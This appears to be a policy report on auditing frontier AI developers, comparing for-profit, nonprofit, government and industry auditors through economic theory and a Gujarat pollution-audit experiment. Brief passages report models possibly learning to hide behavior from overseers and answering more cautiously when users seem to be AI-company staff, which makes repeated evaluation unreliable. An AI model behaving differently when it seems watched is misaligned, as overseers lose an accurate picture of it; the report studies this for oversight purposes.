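# Who should audit frontier AI developers, and how the type of auditor affects the quality of verification

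## What an audit of a frontier AI developer checks, and who can do it

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They make claims about how they train and test these models, how they protect them from theft, and what safeguards they put in place before public release. The companies themselves hold most of the evidence for these claims. An audit is an outsider's check of a developer's claims or practices against a standard. The auditor concludes that the claim holds, that it fails, or that there is too little evidence to tell.

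Six companies have agreed to engage an external auditor by December 31, 2026, under a voluntary accord that their leaders signed at the White House in September, CNA (2026) reported. The accord uses the phrase "auditor or evaluator", but National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that it names no auditors and sets no technical standards for what they must test. A company could arguably keep its promise by hiring an accountancy firm, a research nonprofit, a government laboratory or a body set up by the industry. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warned that two developers could meet the same commitment through assessments of vastly different rigor. Her firm sells such assessments, so she has a commercial interest in qualification rules, but the gap she describes is real.

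The idea of auditing AI developers predates the accord. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) proposed third-party auditing as an alternative to companies assessing themselves. It did not settle on a form for the audits, but called for a task force to research options for conducting and funding them, treating these as separate questions.

### What there is to check

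*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that auditors cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behavior by the AI system, theft of or tampering with models and data, and social harms such as addiction to AI. It also recommends that they examine the whole company, including models it uses only internally. Auditors would have to look at quite different things depending on which claim they were checking.

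An audit may check a developer's claim that its training does not teach a model to work against the people who oversee it. Training rewards some outputs over others, and a badly designed reward can favor a model that hides what it is doing. Apollo Research, which tests models for this kind of behavior, announced in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that it would examine at OpenAI whether training gives models an incentive to subvert control. To check such a claim, an auditor needs the training data, the rewards and saved copies of the model from several points in training, because the finished model alone does not show where its behavior came from.

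A security claim might be that only a few dozen employees can copy a model's weights, the numerical parameters learned in training. Anyone who copies the weights has a copy of the model. To check this claim, the auditor compares the list of permissions with the access logs, and may hire people to try to break in.

A deployment claim is about the product that customers use, for example that it refuses to help with a cyberattack. Anyone with an account can test part of such a claim. But developers keep changing the model and the software around it, and Brundage and colleagues note that a correct conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They propose that auditors state the assumptions behind each finding, and that the finding expire when those assumptions no longer hold.

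Governance claims are about who makes decisions. For example, a company may claim that a committee of independent directors receives the auditor's reports and makes sure that managers fix the problems described in them. An auditor has to check this claim through minutes, correspondence and interviews, because testing a model provides no evidence about it.

### Audits and evaluations

An evaluation is a test of what a model can or tends to do. OpenAI's *strengthening safety with external testing* describes the usual arrangement, in which outside teams apply their own methods and make a claim about one capability. For GPT-5, released in August 2025, these teams tested capabilities including offensive hacking and planning laboratory work.

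Suppose an evaluator finds that a new model completes most of a set of hacking tasks. An auditor may use that result as evidence, but also has to check whether the developer's own tests found the same, which safeguards the developer's policy requires for a model this strong, whether those safeguards were running on the day of release, and who signed off. Brundage and colleagues call it an "abstraction error" to test one component in isolation and draw a conclusion about the whole system or company.

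The two jobs also require different expertise. Technical evaluators understand how models behave and how attackers use them, while assurance professionals know how to examine internal controls and the evidence for them. Desai argues that neither background qualifies someone to assess everything. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko for *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that an audit team must include every role on the development team, because it can't audit a role it lacks.

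Jacek Krywko also reported in September 2026 that no standard exists for a rigorous audit of an AI developer. If an audit is a check against a standard, much of what people now call AI auditing is evaluation plus an expert opinion. Some work falls between evaluation and audit. For example, METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, assessed whole companies for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), drawing on the companies' most capable internal models and non-public information about how they monitor AI use.

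### Levels of access

How much an auditor can find depends partly on how much access to the model the developer gives it. People in the field distinguish three levels of access.

- Black-box access covers a model's inputs and outputs only. The auditor sends requests and reads the answers, much as a customer does.
- Gray-box access adds some internal information. METR's staff, for instance, could read raw chains of thought, the working text that a model produces before it answers.
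- White-box access reaches the model's internal workings, meaning its weights and the activity inside it as it runs. With this an auditor can retrain a copy to see how easily a safeguard comes off, or search the internal activity for something that the answers conceal.

These terms describe access to a model, but an auditor needs access to the company to check security and governance claims. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that the assessors OpenAI engaged in November 2026 may receive source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with researchers, though what OpenAI gives each one depends on the needs of the evaluation.

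Brundage and colleagues propose a scale of four AI Assurance Levels for how much confidence an audit deserves. The auditor relies on information from the company at the lower levels and can rule out material deception by the company at the highest. Brundage and colleagues place the best current practice at the first level and consider the top two not yet feasible, technically or organizationally. By their account, no auditor of any type can currently rule out material deception by a developer.

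### Audit quality and audit intensity

Audit quality is the probability that an existing problem is both found and reported. The definition goes back to the accounting researcher Linda DeAngelo, who proposed a version of it for financial audits in 1981. It splits into two factors:

audit quality = P(auditor finds the problem, given that it exists) × P(auditor reports the problem, given that it found it)

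An audit reveals a problem only if the auditor both finds and reports it. A hypothetical auditor that finds 80 percent of existing problems and reports half of those would reveal 40 percent of all problems. Another that finds only 50 percent but reports 90 percent of those would reveal 45 percent. If the first auditor found every problem but still reported only half, it would reveal 50 percent.

The measure ignores false alarms, so an auditor who rejected every claim would get a perfect score. Quality is also hard to observe from outside because nobody knows how many problems exist. The usual way to estimate it is a backcheck, in which a second, independent checker re-examines a sample of the auditor's work. A backcheck can still miss problems that the second checker is unable to find.

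Audit intensity is how much checking an auditor does: staff time, frequency, depth of access and the share of claims tested. It is far easier to count than audit quality, but it is an imperfect proxy for it. More intensity should generally help auditors detect problems, but it can fail to if they are given the wrong kind of material. Chiodo told Krywko that giving auditors a million documents has the same effect as giving them nothing, because they mainly need access to people. But Chiodo also said that auditors who have a desk in the building and go to the Friday drinks make friends there, and then find it harder to criticize the company. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement a recipe for "cultural capture". If they are right, spending more time on site makes auditors more likely to find a problem but less likely to report it. Both were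 giving expert opinions, and neither offered a measurement of the effect's size.

More testing can also repeat the same mistake. In August 2026, researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit AI laboratory, found that frontier models behave differently depending on who the user appears to be, and answer more cautiously when the user seems to work at an AI company. The effects were small on average, but if a model responds differently to auditors, repeating the same test will not show how it responds to other users.

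### The four types of auditor

Auditor type here means ownership. For-profit firms, such as Schellman and the large accountancy firms familiar from finance, make money by selling audits. They have experience with controls and evidence, and they need clients.

Nonprofit evaluators, such as METR and Transluce, have no shareholders to satisfy, and they have much of the practical experience in testing frontier models that exists outside the companies. Some people can still see them as biased, even when they are independent of the company they audit. Eastland (2026), in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*, reported that Trump administration officials had distrusted the groups best suited to the work because of their ties to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters generally favor slower AI development.

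The third type is a government agency. In the United States this is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), CAISI has agreements with Google, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI to test models before and after release. Most of this testing is evaluation rather than audit.

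An industry association is a body that the companies fund. If it sets rules for its members and inspects them, often under a public regulator, it is a self-regulatory organization, such as the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority for American stockbrokers. National Law Review reports that the accord's signatories have agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, which covers writing rules but not inspecting members.

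Researchers disagree about whether to build up private auditors or a public one. Brundage and colleagues favor an ecosystem of for-profit and nonprofit auditors, so that nobody has to rely entirely on government for expertise, capacity and speed. Several of these researchers work for organizations that assess AI systems. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues instead that, with roughly five frontier laboratories to cover, a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a private market built from scratch. The number of companies does seem important, because five clients are few for a competitive market and an auditor would find it hard to lose any of them. But the Institute concedes that a pre-release check by CAISI is binding only to the extent that the agency has the staff and tools to keep up with every release.

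### What ownership leaves open

People often argue about auditor types as if ownership settled everything else. At least four other questions are separate from it.

OpenAI chose all four of its assessors in November 2026, including two nonprofits, METR and Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that sells software for looking inside models. In many cases OpenAI also approves the members of the assessors' teams and decides which employees they may speak to, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). OpenAI kept control of these decisions even when the assessor was a nonprofit.

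Audit arrangements differ in who chooses the auditor and who pays. Under an auditee-pays arrangement, the audited company does both. Under public appointment, a public body assigns the auditor, regardless of who pays. In Britain, for example, the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates financial firms, can appoint a commercial accountancy or consulting firm to review a bank at the bank's expense. Calling this "a private audit" would obscure its main difference from an ordinary one, which is that the company under review does not choose the reviewer. For AI, Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit, and for standard terms of engagement so that developers cannot shop around for a favorable auditor.

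Who sees the report affects the second factor in audit quality, since a finding that stays with the company's managers doesn't help anyone outside. Brundage and colleagues propose giving full reports to boards and executives, and in some cases to regulators, with a summary or redacted version for everybody else. For its assessment, METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies approved which non-public information could appear in the public one. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in September 2026 that outside evaluators have the right to publish, and that the company be able to redact proprietary or security-sensitive material but not a finding that was merely unfavorable. Edwards doubted that this distinction would hold in practice, telling Krywko that redactions "are going to be a political and commercial question, not a technical one."

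Brundage and colleagues recommend an "auditor of auditors", a nonprofit with government-approved standards and the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation. They model it on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit companies listed in the United States. Such a body could oversee nonprofit evaluators as readily as commercial audit firms.

### What the different kinds of evidence can show

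Nobody has compared the four types of auditor on the same frontier AI developers, so the evidence has to come from several kinds of sources. Economic theory can show which incentives should lead an auditor to look less hard or keep quiet, given certain assumptions, but it seldom gives the size of the effect. Randomized experiments can measure that effect, because when researchers assign auditors or payment rules by lot, a difference in the results comes from the assignment. However, those experiments took place outside AI, and where researchers changed several rules at once, it is hard to tell which one mattered. Observational studies cover many more real audits over longer periods, but companies usually choose their auditors, so an audit firm with bad results may simply have had bad clients. These studies also miss problems that no one ever discovered. Case studies of failures, in finance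 or aviation for example, can trace how an overseer came to miss or suppress something, but researchers pick them because something went wrong, so they don't show how often the same arrangement worked. The record of checks on frontier AI developers is the most relevant evidence, but it covers only a few organizations over a few years. Much of it is visible only through reports whose contents the companies had some say in, and without backchecks it is hard to tell whether an auditor who found no problems missed many. Laws and proposals show which designs people consider workable, but finding out whether those designs work requires the other kinds of evidence.

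## Economic theory of why an auditor's owner and payer matter

An auditor that reports a serious problem can lose the client. Economists who study auditing usually assume that auditors respond to money, job prospects and reputation. They then look for arrangements under which auditors are better off reporting honestly.

### Future fees and the cost of honesty

The best-known account comes from DeAngelo (1981), in *Auditor size and audit quality*, and a companion paper of the same year. Simunic and Stein (1986), in *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing*, set out her argument step by step. The first audit of a company costs the most, because the auditor has to learn how the company works. Auditors bidding for a new client know that later audits will be cheaper, so they offer a first-year fee below their costs, which is called low-balling. They make up the loss in later years,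 when the fee exceeds the cost of the work. An auditor earns these later profits, called client-specific quasi-rents, only while it keeps the client, so a client that can dismiss its auditor can threaten to take them away.

Suppose a hypothetical auditor earns $2 million a year more from one client than its staff could earn on other work. It expects to keep the client for five more years, so the relationship is worth $10 million, ignoring interest. The auditor then finds a serious problem and estimates a 40 percent chance that the client will dismiss it if it reports the problem. Reporting would therefore cost the auditor an average of $4 million, which is 40 percent of $10 million.

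Silence can also cost the auditor money, because somebody else may expose the problem later. Suppose reporting the problem would cost the auditor $4 million, while exposure would cost it $20 million in fines and lost business. If the chance of exposure is 5 percent, silence costs $1 million on average, and an auditor that cares only about money will keep quiet. If the chance is 25 percent, silence costs $5 million on average, and the same auditor will report the problem. The two costs are equal when the chance is 20 percent.

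| Invented case | Cost of reporting | Average cost of silence | Cheaper course |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% chance of dismissal, 5% chance of exposure, $20M penalty | $4M | $1M | Silence |
| Chance of exposure rises to 25% | $4M | $5M | Reporting |
| Penalty rises to $100M, chance of exposure stays at 5% | $4M | $5M | Reporting |
| A public body appoints the auditor, and the client cannot dismiss it | $0 | $1M | Reporting |

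Public appointment protects an honest auditor only if the client has no other way to punish the auditor. Researchers tried random assignment of auditors, together with other changes, in an experiment on environmental audits in Gujarat, India.

DeAngelo also explained why a large auditor might resist pressure from a client. An auditor caught hiding a problem may lose other clients, so its profits from them act as what she called a "collateral bond". Suppose every client is worth $10 million to the invented auditor, and exposure drives away a tenth of its other clients. With 20 other clients, it would lose $20 million, as in the example. With 100, it would lose $100 million, and honesty would be more profitable even at a 5 percent chance of exposure.

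A specialist in frontier AI has a much smaller bond than a large accountancy firm, which has thousands of other clients. If the specialist's whole market were the six companies that signed the White House accord, losing a tenth of its business from the other five would cost it $5 million on average. With a 5 percent chance of exposure, the expected cost of staying silent would be only $250,000. But the bond deters silence only if an auditor's other clients mind having a lenient auditor, and a company with something to hide may prefer one.

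The argument about future fees depends on a significant learning curve in auditing, and Simunic and Stein objected that nobody had demonstrated one. They also found the link between the size of the bond and the probability of discovering a problem very vague. This second objection matters for AI because an audit firm with a lot to lose has a reason to report the problems it finds but may still lack staff who can find them.

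Companies sometimes want a strict auditor. A company going public often replaces its local accountant with a well-known national firm. One explanation, which Simunic and Stein developed, is that investors can't see how carefully an auditor worked, so they rely on its reputation. Managers with good accounts will therefore pay for an auditor that investors trust. This requires investors to know which auditors deserve trust and to offer less for a company's shares when its auditor is weak.

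A large client gives an auditor more reason to be lenient, because it pays more, but also more reason to be strict, because an error in its accounts does more damage to the auditor's reputation. *Does Size Matter?* (2000) compared the two effects in financial auditing. Among companies at risk of failing, an audit office's larger clients were more likely to receive a formal warning about their survival. Reputation seems to have outweighed fees, but bankruptcies and lawsuits regularly reveal bad financial audits, and AI auditors have had far fewer such tests.

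### Skill against independence

Incentives affect how often an auditor reports the problems it finds, but audit quality also depends on how many it finds. To use invented numbers again, suppose a skilled auditor that depends on its client finds 80 percent of existing problems and reports 40 percent of those. Its audit quality is 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32. A less skilled but independent auditor that finds 40 percent and reports 90 percent of those has an audit quality of 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36.

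The independent auditor's quality is only slightly higher. If the skilled auditor reported half of its findings instead of 40 percent, its quality would rise to 0.40, above the independent auditor's. The order would also change if the independent auditor found 35 percent of problems instead of 40, because its quality would fall to 0.315. We therefore can't tell which auditor is better from skill alone or independence alone.

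In this example, each auditor gains more from raising its weaker rate. Raising the skilled auditor's reporting rate by 10 percentage points adds 0.08 to its quality, while raising its detection rate by the same amount adds 0.04. For the independent auditor, raising detection by 10 points adds 0.09, and raising reporting by 10 points adds 0.04. So it makes sense to protect expert evaluators from pressure, and to give an independent but inexperienced agency more technical staff.

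### Collusion between auditor and company

Tirole (1985), in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, looked at the same problem from the point of view of whoever relies on the report. He described a chain of three parties: a principal who wants information, a supervisor who gathers it, and an agent whose work the supervisor checks. The principal could be a bank, the supervisor an auditor, and the agent a company. Voters could also be the principal, with the government supervising a regulated firm for them.

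A principal who can see every payment can remove the supervisor's reason to lie by paying a fixed amount whatever the report says. This fails if the agent can secretly reward the supervisor. In Tirole's example, an engineer samples a worker's pieces and counts the faulty ones, while the principal sees only how many pieces arrive. If the principal pays less for faulty work, the engineer and the worker do best by underreporting faults and splitting the extra pay. The principal then learns nothing from the engineer and has no reason to hire one.

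That extreme result holds only when the principal has no other evidence of quality. If a later outcome reveals something about the work, the principal can tie the supervisor's pay to that outcome. Collusion would also do no harm if the supervisor didn't mind risk and could take on all the financial gains and losses from the agent's work. An auditor that had to pay for all the damage from a missed problem would have a strong reason to report it, but few auditors could pay for the damage from a serious AI accident.

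Hidden rewards to auditors are rarely cash, because cash is easy to trace. Tirole noted that defense contractors give jobs to officials they have dealt with, and can always claim to have hired them for their talent. Even a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for free may want early access to the developer's next model, and its staff may want to work for the developer one day.

Favors are easier to exchange when two parties expect to deal with each other for years. Tirole therefore saw an advantage in short relationships, and cited consulting firms and civil servants who move between posts. But if auditors need time to learn how a company works, frequent rotation loses some of that knowledge. A developer that often changes auditors could get reports that are independent but written by people who barely understand its systems.

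An auditor can also collude by agreeing not to look for problems. In *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, Bac and Kucuksenel (2006) extended the model to a supervisor who accepts a reward to stop monitoring. This lowers the probability of finding a problem, the first factor in audit quality, and leaves no suppressed finding for anyone to uncover. They showed that the principal can ignore this risk when supervision is cheap and likely to produce information. Auditing a frontier model is seldom cheap, so whoever appoints the auditor probably has to check how thoroughly it looked as well as whether it reported honestly.

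### Shopping for a favorable result

A company that can choose among several auditors can get a favorable opinion without corrupting any of them. Credit ratings are the standard example. A rating agency grades how likely a borrower is to repay its debts, and the borrower, called the issuer, usually pays for the rating. As Lee and Schantl (2017) explain, issuers can see a rating privately before deciding whether to buy it. They can therefore leave bad ratings unpublished.

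Suppose honest auditors mistakenly pass an unsafe model 20 percent of the time and make their mistakes independently. If the developer asks two of them and publishes only the better result, the chance of a pass rises to 36 percent. With five auditors, it rises to 67 percent. The public sees one favorable report from an honest auditor and has no way of knowing about the other four.

After top-rated mortgage securities collapsed in 2007 and 2008, *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2012) modeled shopping together with two other problems: agencies that understate risk to attract business, and investors who take ratings at face value. It found that competition between agencies can make outcomes worse. A 2009 version of the paper shows that two agencies with the same rating policy as a single agency serve investors less well, because the issuer has a second agency to turn to.

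This result depends on trusting investors. Bolton and colleagues find that agencies inflate ratings more when a larger share of investors is naive, or when the agencies would lose less from a damaged reputation. Sophisticated investors would be suspicious of a single published rating. The audience for AI audits includes large business customers with security teams, but also legislators and ordinary users, many of whom would probably read "independently audited" and not investigate further.

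Bolton and colleagues propose that issuers pay for a rating before they know the result, and that every rating be made public. The agency then gets its fee whatever it concludes, and the issuer can't hide a bad rating. For AI, the equivalent would be a public register of every audit a developer commissions, with each audit listed before work on it starts. The developer could still give the next contract to the most lenient auditor, so auditors would still have a financial reason to be lenient unless somebody else chose them.

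### Why government agencies may look less hard

A government agency doesn't depend on fees from a client that can dismiss it, but its officials can still come to serve the industry they oversee, which economists call regulatory capture. George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Companies organize to influence a rule because each has a lot of money at stake, while most citizens have too little at stake to do the same.

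Jean-Jacques Laffont and Tirole later treated capture as a special case of collusion. In their model, an agency knows something about a company that the legislature doesn't, and the company is willing to reward the agency for keeping it secret. The more the company would lose if the information came out, the more it will offer. The legislature can respond by rewarding the agency for what it reveals, or by changing the rules so that the company gains less from secrecy. If the legislature could get the same information elsewhere, such as from a second auditor, the agency's silence would be worth less to the company.

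A government inspector on a fixed salary earns no more for finding a hard problem than for missing it. Citizens are also badly placed to supervise inspectors, because they know little about the work and no single citizen has much reason to learn more. Tirole showed that public supervisors would work less hard under assumptions like these, but he doubted that the assumptions fit the facts. From what he called fairly casual evidence, mainly from France, it wasn't clear to him that public supervisors worked less hard than private shareholders or learned less about their firms. Professional pride and the hope of promotion may also give government inspectors some of the motivation that private auditors get from fees.

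### When private contractors cut corners

A government can also hire a private firm to do the checking. Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Proper Scope of Government*, modeled the choice between employing people to provide a service and contracting it out. They assume that the contract is incomplete, meaning it can't describe every aspect of quality, so the provider can lower quality without breaking the contract.

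In the model, the provider can put effort *e* into cutting costs and effort *i* into improving quality. Cutting costs saves c(e) but reduces the benefit to society by b(e). Improving quality adds β(i) to that benefit, net of the cost of delivering the improvement. Each unit of effort costs the provider 1, so the provider adds effort until one more unit would return exactly 1. In the conditions below, a prime marks the effect of one more unit of effort, and λ measures how hard a government employee is to replace, from 0 (easily replaced) to 1 (irreplaceable).

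| | Effort on cutting costs | Effort on improving quality |
|---|---|---|
| Best for society | c′(e) − b′(e) = 1 | β′(i) = 1 |
| Private contractor | c′(e) = 1 | ½ β′(i) = 1 |
| Government employee | (λ/2)(c′(e) − b′(e)) = 1 | (λ/2) β′(i) = 1 |

The private contractor's condition omits b′(e), the damage to quality, because the government bears that damage while the contractor keeps the savings. The contractor therefore cuts costs too far. It also does too little to improve quality, because it must negotiate with the government for extra payment and gets only half of the gain. A government employee needs permission to cut costs or improve quality. This prevents excessive cost cutting, but the employee receives at most half the gain from a good idea, and less if the government can hire someone else to carry it out.

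Hart and colleagues conclude that contracting out works better when cutting costs does little damage to quality. Public provision works better when the damage nearly cancels the savings and either there is little room for better methods or government employees have about as much reason as contractors to develop them.

An audit contract can specify the number of staff days and the claims to test, but it can hardly specify how carefully somebody reads a model's transcripts or whether the auditor spends another week on a result that looks odd. A for-profit auditor on a fixed fee keeps the money it saves by doing less of this work, even when a public body appointed it and the developer can't dismiss it. Public appointment therefore addresses the auditor's fear of losing a client, but not its incentive to do less work. A nonprofit has no owners to receive the savings, which should weaken that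 incentive, though one with a small budget may still skip tests.

Hart and colleagues assumed that the savings from a cut are always at least as large as the damage it does. That assumption may be too favorable to private auditors of AI, who could save a few days' work and miss a flaw that does the public far more harm than the work saved was worth. However, methods for auditing AI are new and have much room to improve, which favors private firms. A government could reasonably contract out tests with a measurable result, such as an attempt to break into a developer's network, and have its own staff judge whether a safety case is convincing.

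Competition helps when customers can judge quality. Hart and colleagues think it would improve private schools, because parents can take their children elsewhere, but would help less in health care, where patients often can't tell whether a hospital skimped on care. Auditing looks more like health care, because a careful audit and a careless one can both end in a clean report.

Their main application was private prisons, which show how incomplete a detailed standard can be. The American Correctional Association had 463 standards for adult prisons. Most required a written policy on a subject but didn't specify what it should contain. In Tennessee, a private prison reported 214 injuries to prisoners and staff over 15 months, compared with 21 and 51 at two state prisons. The prisons may have counted injuries differently, but the state rated all three as excellent.

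The government doesn't always enforce the terms a contract does contain. ESMOR ran a detention center in New Jersey for the federal immigration service, after winning the contract with a low bid that assumed low wages. It hired former warehouse guards, failed to give them the training it had promised, and told them not to share information with the government officials on site. A riot broke out in June 1995. Hart and colleagues also fault the immigration service for not acting on the violations when it could have.

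Politicians may decide whether to contract out based on their own interests. In the model, a corrupt politician contracts out too much because a private owner can pay a larger bribe for a contract than an employee can for a job. A politician who wants to reward public-sector unions contracts out too little.

### Industry associations and shared reputation

An accident at one company can damage others if the public can't tell them apart. Andrew King, Michael Lenox and Michael Barnett called this a reputation commons in 2002, by analogy with a pasture that many farmers share and each has reason to overgraze. A shared reputation gives companies a reason to police each other, and sometimes to hide each other's failures.

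Suppose an accident at one of six AI companies would cost the industry $600 million in lost customers and stricter rules, split equally among them. The company most at risk could prevent the accident by spending $150 million, but it won't do so on its own because it would bear only $100 million of the loss. The other five would lose $500 million between them, so they have good reason to set up an association that inspects members and makes them spend the money.

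Now suppose the association's inspectors discover a failure that outsiders don't know about. Publishing it would cost the members $600 million. If the association hides it, there is a 25 percent chance it comes out anyway, in which case the cover-up would double the damage to $1.2 billion. Hiding it therefore costs $300 million on average, half as much as publishing. With these invented numbers, the same association would work hard to prevent failures and then conceal the ones it found. The members would prefer to publish only if the chance of exposure were above 50 percent.

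This argument depends on outsiders judging the industry as a group. If customers can tell a careful developer from a careless one, the careful developer gains business when its rival fails, so it has reason to want the failure made public and less reason to help the rival improve. An association that named individual members in its reports would help customers tell them apart, but members who expected to do badly would resist being named.

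### Markets for private regulators

Some proposals try to combine private expertise with public authority. In a regulatory market, the government licenses private regulators and requires companies to buy their services. The idea's main proponents are the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) applies the idea to AI. The government decides which outcomes the regulators must achieve, such as a maximum rate for a certain kind of accident. The private regulators compete to find better ways of achieving them. The government checks the regulators and can withdraw a license.

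This differs from self-regulation because the government, not the industry, sets the outcomes. Hadfield and Clark expect the market to attract money and talent that a public agency could not, but they acknowledge in *Regulatory Markets* (2023) that such markets will not work in all circumstances. Laws on independent verification organizations (IVOs), private auditors that a government licenses to verify AI developers, follow a similar design.

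Companies that choose their own regulator can pick a lenient one, so this design depends on the government's threat to revoke a lenient regulator's license. A regulator that loses its license loses all its clients at once. For the hypothetical auditor with six clients worth $10 million each, that would cost $60 million, so a chance of exposure of about 7 percent would be enough to make honesty more profitable. But the government has to be willing to carry out the threat. If only two or three regulators understand frontier models, closing one would leave a serious gap in oversight.

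*Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) examines how the government should pay these regulators. It uses an evolutionary model, in which companies and regulators gradually adopt whatever strategies earn more. It compares "bounty incentives", which pay a regulator only when it catches unsafe behavior, with "vigilant incentives", which pay unless the regulator fails to detect it.

Bounties make the market unstable, even though they seem to give regulators a better reason to look hard for violations. The model assumes that companies respond to how likely their regulator is to catch them. Suppose a company behaves safely under a vigilant regulator and unsafely under a careless one that catches 20 percent of violations. With a bounty of $1 million, the vigilant regulator earns nothing because there are no violations to catch, while the careless one earns $200,000 on average, so regulators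 would learn to be careless. Under vigilant incentives of the same size, the vigilant regulator earns $1 million and the careless one earns $200,000 on average, if the government discovers every violation the regulator missed.

Bova and colleagues also calculate how well regulators must detect unsafe systems before companies change their behavior, and treat this threshold as a crucial measure of the market's health. They recommend moderate payments because generous ones can lead to overregulation, but make an exception where an accident would greatly harm people outside the company. They conclude that a regulatory market handles these trade-offs under uncertainty much better than direct government regulation.

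That conclusion still requires a vigilant government regulator to check the private ones. Suppose vigilance costs a private regulator an extra $300,000 per company, leaving it $700,000 of the $1 million payment. A careless regulator misses 80 percent of violations and loses its payment only when the government finds out. If the government discovers one in ten missed violations, the careless regulator keeps $920,000 on average, more than the vigilant one. The government would have to discover about 38 percent of missed violations to make vigilance more profitable.

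## Randomized experiments on auditors and inspectors

If auditors respond to fees and the risk of exposure, as the economic models assume, changing who hires and pays them should change what they report. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested this on private firms that audit factories in Gujarat, India (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

### Private auditors of factories in Gujarat

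The High Court of Gujarat set up the audit scheme in 1996 because government inspections did not seem to be enforcing the state's pollution limits. Plants that were likely to pollute heavily had to hire and pay an auditor every year. The auditor spent about a day at the plant in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in its wastewater and chimney gases, and sent the results to the plant and to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The scheme had rules to keep auditors honest. Each audit team needed four people with relevant degrees, and the regulator had to recertify the team every two years. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed false reports could lose its certificate.

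Prices suggested that these rules weren't working. Plants that hired their own auditor paid about $480 on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, by far the most common kind in the study, cost about $800. Many auditors were probably not taking all the required measurements. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), the same researchers' report to one of the project's funders, adds that many of the auditors with the best reputations had cut back or stopped auditing, saying they couldn't produce accurate reports at a profit.

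The experiment ran in 2009 and 2010 and covered 473 plants around Gujarat's two largest cities, Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers drew lots to move 233 plants to a new system, while the other 240 went on hiring their own auditors. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central pool of money paid the auditor a fixed fee of about $900, which covered the cost of proper measurements and a small profit.
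- Engineering colleges backchecked a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings. They arrived unannounced, typically about 10 days after the auditor.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the backchecks earned more. The most accurate half received about $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also backchecked some of the plants that had hired their own auditors, without warning those auditors. This let the researchers compare auditors' readings with independent ones under both systems.

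The auditors hired by the plants reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the soot and dust in chimney gases. The backcheckers found that 59 percent did. The auditors also reported that 73 percent of plants emitted between 75 and 100 percent of the limit, but the backcheckers found only 19 percent in that range. Some plants were much cleaner than their auditors had reported. Duflo and colleagues suggest that auditors found it cheaper to write down a number slightly below the limit than to measure, even when the true number would have pleased the client.

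The pattern was similar for water pollution. Across all pollutants, the researchers' estimates work out roughly as follows:

| | Plant hires the auditor | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to backcheckers | 56% | 62% |
| Readings within the limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Difference (false reports of compliance) | 29 points | 5 points |

The new system therefore removed about four-fifths of the false reports. These figures also give a rough estimate of audit quality, if we assume that auditors seldom reported a clean reading as a violation. Under the old system, 44 percent of readings were over the limit and auditors reported only 15 or 16 percent as over it, so they revealed about 35 percent of violations. Under the new system, they revealed about 86 percent.

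The auditors were private firms under both systems, and some firms worked under both at once (9 of 42 in the first year and 15 of 34 in the second). The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when it audited a plant in the new system. So the improvement did not come just from better firms volunteering for the new system. A within-firm comparison that also took the backchecks into account had much less data, and the difference was in the same direction but no longer statistically significant.

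### Which part of the reform mattered

Duflo and colleagues introduced the reform as a package, and 473 plants were too few to test each part separately. They also doubt that some of the parts would work alone. If plants could still choose their auditors, even an auditor facing backchecks would have reason to build a reputation for leniency. Without backchecks, an auditor might just keep a higher fee or return it to the plant as a discount. Without a fixed fee, a randomly assigned auditor and the plant could agree on a price too low to pay for the measurements.

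There is some evidence on two of the parts, accuracy pay and backchecks. When accuracy pay began in the second year, the pollution levels that auditors reported under the new system jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely readings vary, with no similar change at the other plants. But every auditor in the new system got accuracy pay at the same time, so something else that changed that January could have caused the jump. The researchers also found what they call tentative evidence that auditors who had recently had a backcheck at one plant that hired them reported more accurately at other plants that hired them.

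The Gujarat experiment tested these changes as a package, so it doesn't show how much a government would gain by only taking over the appointment of auditors or only centralizing their payment. Many proposals for AI make just one of those two changes.

### From honest reports to less pollution

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups and found it was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system. Nearly all of the fall was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, an increase that could also have been due to chance.

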